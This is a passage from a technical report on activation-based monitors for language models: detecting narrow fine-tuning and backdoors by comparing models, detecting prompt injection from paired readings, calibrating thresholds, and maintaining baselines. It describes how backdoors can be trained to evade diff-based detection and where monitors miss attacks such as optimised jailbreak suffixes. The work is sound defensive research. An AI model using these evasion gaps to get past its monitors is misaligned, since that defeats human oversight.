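Activation-matched finetuning is a way to find prompts on which two models differ unusually. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues instead looked for what differs on every prompt. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some their own and some from other researchers. Each had been fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice.

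They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. Then they translated the averages into words and added them to the model's activations as it wrote. For the baking model, the words included "culinary", and with the averages added, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista. An AI agent that received these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, though it was allowed ten times as many exchanges with the models.

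The trace seems to come from overfitting to training data that is all about one thing. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it, and with equal amounts of unrelated and narrow text, the agents no longer averaged more than 2 points out of 5. Broad training on chats left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrowly trained research models, and an ordinary commercial model would probably be much harder to read.

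Later methods recover some of what this one loses. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens, without using activations. It found more relevant words at every mixture tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a network that puts activation differences into sentences. The network named the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one, often without a prompt designed for the purpose.

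These comparisons can still miss a backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored models with a penalty for behaving differently from the original on prompts without the trigger. Activation and output comparisons then ranked words related to the backdoor much lower. Comparing the models' weights still worked, but other changes defeated that method, and no method withstood every attack.

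A monitor that scores individual inputs can't use the trace of narrow training. The trace is much the same on every input, so it is part of the average normal difference, which the monitor has to subtract to find inputs that stand out.

### What both readings share

Pairing can't detect an anomaly that affects both sets of activations equally. If a user asks for malware directly, the request is already there before the model reads any document, so an activation delta doesn't reveal it. Similarly, if the suspect model and the clean model both descend from a model with a backdoor, both may respond to the trigger in the same way.

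Recall also falls when the counterpart shares only part of the anomaly's effect. In the example at the start, the anomaly added 5 to one reading, and the difference between that reading and its counterpart had a standard deviation of 2. If 60% of the effect also reaches the counterpart, the difference changes by only 2, and recall drops from 57% to 9%.

A trained reference can also learn the anomaly. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the hidden behaviour also occurs on prompts that are common in the training corpus. A topic that appears in one conversation in a thousand would contribute about ten of the 10,000 prompts, and it is not known whether ten are enough for the reference to learn the behaviour. Learning of this kind might partly explain the weak censorship signal, since WildChat is multilingual and probably includes some questions about Chinese politics.

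A reading at the last token of the prompt can miss processing that begins during the reply, such as when the assistant decides how to describe a failed tool call. The researchers found in their tests that models that began to misbehave several tokens into the reply already stood out at the end of the prompt, but they don't know whether this holds for behaviour that starts much later. An operator could compare the models throughout the reply, but both models would have to process the same reply, because otherwise the difference would mostly reflect their different wording.

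### The cost of a second reading

Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation, and a second reading gives up part of that advantage. With the template that Abdelnabi and colleagues used, the model makes one pass over the user's request and another over the full input, in addition to producing its answer. The extra passes generate no text, so they take relatively little computation. In preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, detectors that read a single layer worked as well without the template. Without the template, an operator could take the first reading when the model reaches the end of the request and the second at the end of the document, with almost no extra computation.

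A reference model of the same size as the main model roughly doubles the work of processing each prompt, and the operator needs memory for both models. The operator also has to train a new reference whenever the main model changes. This is practical for an occasional audit, since all the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues together took tens of hours on graphics processors. On a busy service, a reference model would make more sense as a second check on inputs that a monitor needing less compute has flagged.

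### Harmless differences and the need for normal pairs

A large difference between two models may have a cause other than tampering. When two teams each train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the models will disagree about some of those requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such disagreement from tampering.

As a check, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches the weights for the trigger, often ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The method had detected that the model had learned to recognise those words, not that they activated a backdoor. A second apparent success, involving words of refusal, also disappeared when they compared it with the control.

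An auditor can do the same by scoring a few harmlessly fine-tuned models alongside the suspect. For live inputs, a monitor can use a sample of normal pairs. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned training examples, builds a harmless counterpart for each example from clean ones. The paper warns that a large remaining difference between the two doesn't prove poisoning, because some legitimate variation is peculiar to the example. The method therefore looks for a shift shared by many examples, which could reveal a repeated attack but not a single unusual one.

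A monitor needs normal pairs even when both readings come from one model. Reading a harmless document always changes the activations, so the average difference within a normal pair isn't zero. Measuring how much the differences vary requires a sample of normal pairs. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, which compares successive layers, needs its 200 calibration examples for the same reason.

The sample must also cover the tasks the monitor will see. Abdelnabi and colleagues had the model Mixtral summarise harmless WildChat conversations, which are full of instructions that users had given to another chatbot. The distance between the two readings averaged 1.15 (standard deviation 0.31) for these conversations, compared with 0.55 (0.19) for ordinary clean passages and 1.57 (0.16) for poisoned ones. If the distances are Gaussian, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary clean passages is 0.99,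 and it would flag about 70% of the harmless conversations.

When the researchers then told the model more firmly to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the average distance fell to 0.54, and the same threshold would flag about 1%. The wording of the standard instructions can change the normal differences, so an operator who edits those instructions should collect new pairs.

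## Setting thresholds, combining baselines and keeping them current

Each baseline described so far produces a score, and the operator must decide how high a score has to be to raise an alarm. Most of the thresholds above assume that normal scores are Gaussian. That assumption is least reliable in the far tail, where a 1% limit lies. Operators can avoid the assumption by ranking each new score among the scores of normal examples.

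### Thresholds based on ranks

Statisticians call this approach conformal. The operator sets aside n normal examples that played no part in building the baseline and computes their scores. A new input with score s is then compared with this calibration set, which gives it a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is no higher than the operator's chosen false positive rate. With 99 calibration examples and a chosen rate of 1%, an input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/100 and triggers an alarm. If even one calibration example scores at least as high as the input, the p-value is at least 2/100 and the input passes.

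The method assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new normal input were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states the general result that the error rate can't exceed the chosen rate, however the scores are distributed. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to anomaly detection.

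With n examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 examples and a 0.1% rate at least 999. A record of 30 messages from one user can't support any rate below 1/31, or 3.2%.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues explain that the true false positive rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. With 99 examples and a target of 1%, the true rate is above 2% for about one set in seven and above 3% for one in twenty. With 999 examples, it is above 2% for only about one set in 200.

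*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, gives log(0.05) / log(1 − rate) as the smallest number of examples needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit.

| False positive rate | Examples needed on average | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.25% | 399 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

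*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) reports that 150 normal images are too few to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, though they are enough to guarantee it on average. Reaching that confidence with 299 examples means setting the threshold at the highest normal score. The true false positive rate then averages only 0.33%, and recall for an anomaly that shifts scores by 3 standard deviations falls from 75% to roughly 60%.

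For a user with 30 messages, an operator who needs a 1% limit can go back to assuming a distribution. The prediction interval described by Coskun then puts the limit about 2.5 standard deviations above the user's mean. But if the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, this limit flags 3% of normal messages even when the mean and standard deviation are exactly right. The operator can instead compute how far each message's score lies from its sender's set point and rank that deviation among deviations from many other users. One message from each of 99 users is enough for a 1% rate, but that rate is an average over users, and those whose scores fluctuate most will still get more alarms.

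Operators can also limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for batches of inputs. In a batch of m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the kth-lowest p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share of false alarms. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

If 100 messages in a million are anomalous and the operator accepts that 10% of flagged messages will be false alarms, catching all 100 means flagging about 111. The flagged messages' p-values would have to be below about 1 in 90,000, so the operator would need about 90,000 calibration examples, and every anomaly would have to score higher than all of them.

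### When calibration data and traffic differ

Exchangeability is hard to achieve. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on four models and set each threshold to flag 5% of a collection of curated instructions. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with harmless and harmful reference prompts at successive layers. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, the false positive rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

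The researchers had calibrated on only 200 curated prompts. Equally small samples of real prompts produced a lower false positive rate for MTK, so the small sample size wasn't the main problem.

Recalibrating on real prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also raised the threshold, and on Llama-2 average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. MTK missed almost all attacks of some kinds. For attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request, it had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but a recall of 0.2%. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Similar attacks can have scores so close together that a small error in the threshold can determine whether the monitor catches nearly all of them or hardly any.

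The share of a probe's readings above its threshold can be lower or higher on a specific kind of text than on general text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of a probe's readings on general text were above its threshold, compared with 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

Exchangeability also fails if the same examples are used to build the baseline and set its threshold. This overlap probably contributed to the excess false alarms of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting. Contaminated calibration data instead cause missed anomalies. If 5% of the calibration examples are anomalies that score above all normal inputs, a 1% threshold catches only about a fifth of new anomalies of the same kind, however extreme their scores.

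Operators must also count independent cases, not messages. In one test, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false positive rate. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao warns against reporting this as a false positive rate of zero.

Each calibration case should match what an alarm interrupts, whether that is a single step or a whole task. Suppose an agent's task has ten steps and the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of normal tasks should therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score from each normal task.

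Gao calibrated a threshold on 100 normal cases from a benchmark of agents that read injected instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The threshold was meant to flag at most 10% of normal cases, but it flagged 14 of the 75 in the test set (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had been exchangeable, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been below 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and treating each group of ten attempts as one case couldn't correct for that difference.

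### Guarantees for separate groups

An error rate that holds for traffic as a whole may not hold for any group within it. Vovk gives the example of a method that makes errors for 10% of men and 0% of women, and points out that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%. A text-based monitor that Gao tested for comparison had an overall false positive rate of 2.67%. Both false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.29%, though that is only 2 of 14 cases.

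The remedy is to rank each input only among calibration examples from its own group:

p = (1 + number of scores in the same group at least as high as s) / (number of examples in the group + 1)

If the examples within each group are exchangeable with new ones, the chosen rate then holds for every group. This version is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Vovk, Lindsay and colleagues introduced it in *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, listed in *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*.

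The minimum sample size applies to each group, so eight tasks need 792 examples in total for a 1% false positive rate. An operator who treats every user as a group can't guarantee a rate below 3.2% for a user with 30 messages. Groups also can't be made arbitrarily small. Vovk proves that, except for objects that recur exactly, a method can guarantee its error rate for every individual object only if its predictions are too vague to be useful. The operator therefore has to decide which groups should have equal false positive rates, and a group nobody thought of, such as speakers of an unexpected language, has no guarantee.

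### Thresholds for a cyber-misuse probe

A monitor built for a large commercial model provides a practical example of calibration. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam at every token and looks for help with cyberattacks. It is a supervised probe, trained on more than a million labelled passages, so it has no baseline of the kind discussed here. Its developers still had to choose thresholds for several kinds of input and keep the overall number of false alarms within a budget. They did it as follows:

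1. They divided each recorded session into passages and gave each passage the highest score of any of its tokens.
2. They chose one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance, because harmless requests and harmless assistance have different score distributions. Each threshold flagged the same share of harmless passages.
3. They moved both thresholds up or down by the same amount until no more than 5% of harmless validation sessions contained an alarm.
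4. They kept these thresholds for all later tests.

Alfano and colleagues calibrated on whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. The 5% budget doesn't determine how strict the two thresholds should be relative to each other, since many pairs would meet it. They set the relative strictness in the second step and haven't compared other ways of setting it.

At this setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. With a budget of 1%, it flagged 0.98% of harmless sessions but caught only 65.0% of harmful passages.

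The overall rate was close to the target, but the rate varied widely between sources in the test data. The table also includes a separate collection of real coding sessions.

| Source | Harmless sessions flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (separate test) | 0.56% |
| Simulated attacks and harmless tasks | 2.48% |
| Sessions from deployment | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
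| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.30% |

The figure for Gray Swan is imprecise, with a standard error of more than 8 points. Even excluding it, the rates for the other sources differ by a factor of 17. The thresholds initially equalise the rates for requests and assistance, but the procedure does not equalise rates across sources.

The probe flagged a larger share of harmless passages (10.83%) than of harmless sessions, because most of the flagged passages were in sessions that also contained harm. In those sessions, it flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. The researchers read some of the flagged passages and many appeared to be harmful, so labelling errors explain part of the difference.

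### Combining baselines

An operator who runs all four kinds of baseline has to turn four scores into one decision. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm whenever any baseline does. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and the alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. A service with a million messages a day would get about 39,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from a single baseline.

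If the operator gives each baseline a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the total can't exceed 1%, even if the alarms aren't independent. Each baseline then needs 399 calibration examples, and a per-task baseline with a guarantee for each of eight tasks needs 3,192. The stricter thresholds also reduce recall, from 75% to 58% for an anomaly that shifts only one baseline's score by 3 standard deviations.

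The shares don't have to be equal. A company that worries most about stolen accounts could give its per-user baseline 0.7% and the other three 0.1% each, though a rate of 0.1% takes 999 examples.

An operator can also calibrate the combination directly. The operator uses one set of examples to convert the four scores to p-values, then finds the lowest of the four for each of at least 99 further examples. Each new input is ranked against those examples by its own lowest p-value. The cyber probe's developers similarly moved their two thresholds together. If the four baselines tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, direct calibration allows lower thresholds than an equal split of the budget.

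Other rules miss different anomalies. Suppose two baselines produce independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly adds 3 to one or both scores. The table shows recall when every rule has an overall false positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | Anomaly raises one score | Anomaly raises both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the first baseline | 75% or 1% | 75% |
| Flag if either raises an alarm (0.5% each) | 67% | 89% |
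| Flag only if both raise an alarm (10% each) | 10% | 92% |
| Add the two scores | 42% | 97% |

The main reason to use several baselines is that they respond to different anomalies, so requiring them to agree works well only for anomalies that both respond to. A rule that requires the population-wide and per-user baselines to agree would miss most account takeovers and most users who were malicious from the start, because usually only one of the two baselines responds to each. Requiring agreement is more useful for similar readings, such as those from two layers compared with the same baseline.

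Adding the scores is best when an anomaly raises both slightly. But a low score can cancel a high one, as probably happened to the tool-call lies in MOOD.

In a third arrangement, one baseline screens all inputs and another reviews those it flags. If the thresholds are the same, this catches the same inputs as the agreement rule with less computation. A reference model that would double the computation if it ran on every prompt adds only about 10% if it runs on a tenth of them. Alfano and colleagues mention similar cascades, in which a probe that needs little computation selects sessions for a check that needs more.

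The review can only remove alarms, so an operator should choose the screen according to what it misses and set its threshold fairly low. A population-wide baseline would be a poor screen for prompts that trigger a backdoor but otherwise look ordinary, because those prompts would never reach the reference model that might expose them.

The figures in the table assume that the baselines raise false alarms independently, which is unlikely. A normal message with a strange format may be far from all four baselines at once. With 1% thresholds, the false positive rate for "any alarm" is then between 1% and 4%. The agreement rule is riskier because, with two thresholds of 10%, its false positive rate could be as high as 10%. Operators should therefore measure the rate of the complete rule on normal examples instead of multiplying the separate rates.

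### Checking a baseline after a change

A baseline describes one model with one set of standard instructions and one mixture of traffic, so it needs rechecking when any of these changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one version of a model still worked on updated versions. Most did after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The fine-tuned model usually still represented the relevant information, but in a different direction from the one the probe read. The paper recommends checking every monitor after any change to the weights and, if one has become unreliable, first trying to realign the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels.

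An anomaly baseline should be easier to repair after a model change if the operator still has the text of the reference sample. The operator can run that text through the new model and recompute the mean, covariance matrix and threshold. This isn't possible for a per-user baseline if the operator has stored only running averages to protect privacy. After a major model change, the operator may have to rebuild that baseline from scratch.

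Operators could adapt a practice from clinical laboratories to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the traffic. Coskun describes how laboratories regularly measure control samples and accept the instrument's results if the control reading is within 2 standard deviations of its mean. An operator could similarly run a fixed set of prompts through the model every day. If the activations on those prompts stay the same while alarms become more frequent, the traffic has probably changed. If the activations change, somebody has changed the model, its instructions or the software that runs it.

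Laboratories also have a quick check for a reference interval that they adopt from elsewhere. They test 20 fresh samples from healthy people and accept the interval if no more than two results fall outside it. The binomial distribution gives the chance that an interval passes:

| True share of healthy results outside | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5%, as intended | 92% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 21% |

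The check will usually catch an interval that is badly wrong, but one with twice the intended rate passes two times out of three. For a monitor with a 1% target, the check is nearly useless, because a true rate of 5% would pass 92% of the time. A larger check would score 1,000 fresh normal inputs and accept the baseline if it flags no more than 15. A baseline with a true rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% about 15% of the time. Like calibration, this check needs independent inputs. None of the studies described here has tested such a check on activations.

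A monitor with a baseline so broad that it never raises an alarm would pass every check of this kind. The operator should therefore also score a fixed set of known anomalies and compare recall with its earlier value.

An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows why the collection should be varied. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the attack it kept missing, then recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for the targeted attack from 44% to 32% and average recall for the others from 47% to 10%. Testing the Llama-3 change only on the targeted attack would have missed the drop in recall for the others.

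An operator can watch the p-values to notice changes in traffic between these checks. While traffic matches the calibration set, about 10% of p-values should be below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. If 20% are below 0.1, normal traffic has probably changed, since real anomalies are rarely that common.

Standard tests for such a change can raise more false alarms than intended. Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, assumes that they are independent. But all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, and if its scores are low by chance, every new p-value is slightly too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, and they provide a correction.

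### Frozen and rolling baselines

Traffic also changes too slowly for any single day to stand out. Suppose a user's scores drift upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a week, perhaps because the accountant is taking on more technical clients. After 20 weeks, a frozen baseline is 2 standard deviations behind, and a threshold that flagged 1% of this user's normal messages at the start now flags 37%.

A rolling baseline uses only recent data. If it averages the previous four weeks, its data are 2.5 weeks old on average, so it lags by just 0.25 standard deviations and the false positive rate stays at about 1.9%.

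A shorter window reduces the lag but contains fewer messages, so its mean is less precise. For someone who sends five independent messages a week, the four-week mean has a standard error of 0.22, about as large as the lag. A window of three or four weeks gives this user the smallest total error, but one week is better for someone who sends 100 messages a week. These calculations assume a steady drift, whose speed an operator would have to estimate from older records. Coskun tests a patient's earlier results for a trend before calculating a personal interval, and the same test would be sensible here.

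Because a rolling baseline adapts to drift, it can absorb slow harmful change as well as harmless change. In the example, the scores are 3 standard deviations above their original level after 30 weeks, but the rolling baseline still flags only 1.9% of the messages, whereas the frozen one flags 75%. The drift could come from growing misuse or from a new group of clients, and neither score distinguishes the two.

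Keeping flagged messages out of the record, as recommended earlier for personal baselines, helps more against sudden changes than slow ones, since most messages in a slow drift never raise an alarm. But when a sudden change is legitimate, such as a change of job, most new messages are flagged and stay out of the record, so the baseline hardly adapts until somebody reviews them.

An operator can keep both a rolling and a frozen baseline, using the rolling one to set daily limits and comparing the two means every week. If they differed by more than, say, 1 standard deviation, someone would read a sample of recent messages before the rolling baseline was updated again. At a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a week, the rolling baseline's four-week mean reaches that point after about three months. If the messages are harmless, the reviewer can make the current baseline the new frozen one and keep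 the old one on file in case the approval turns out to be a mistake.
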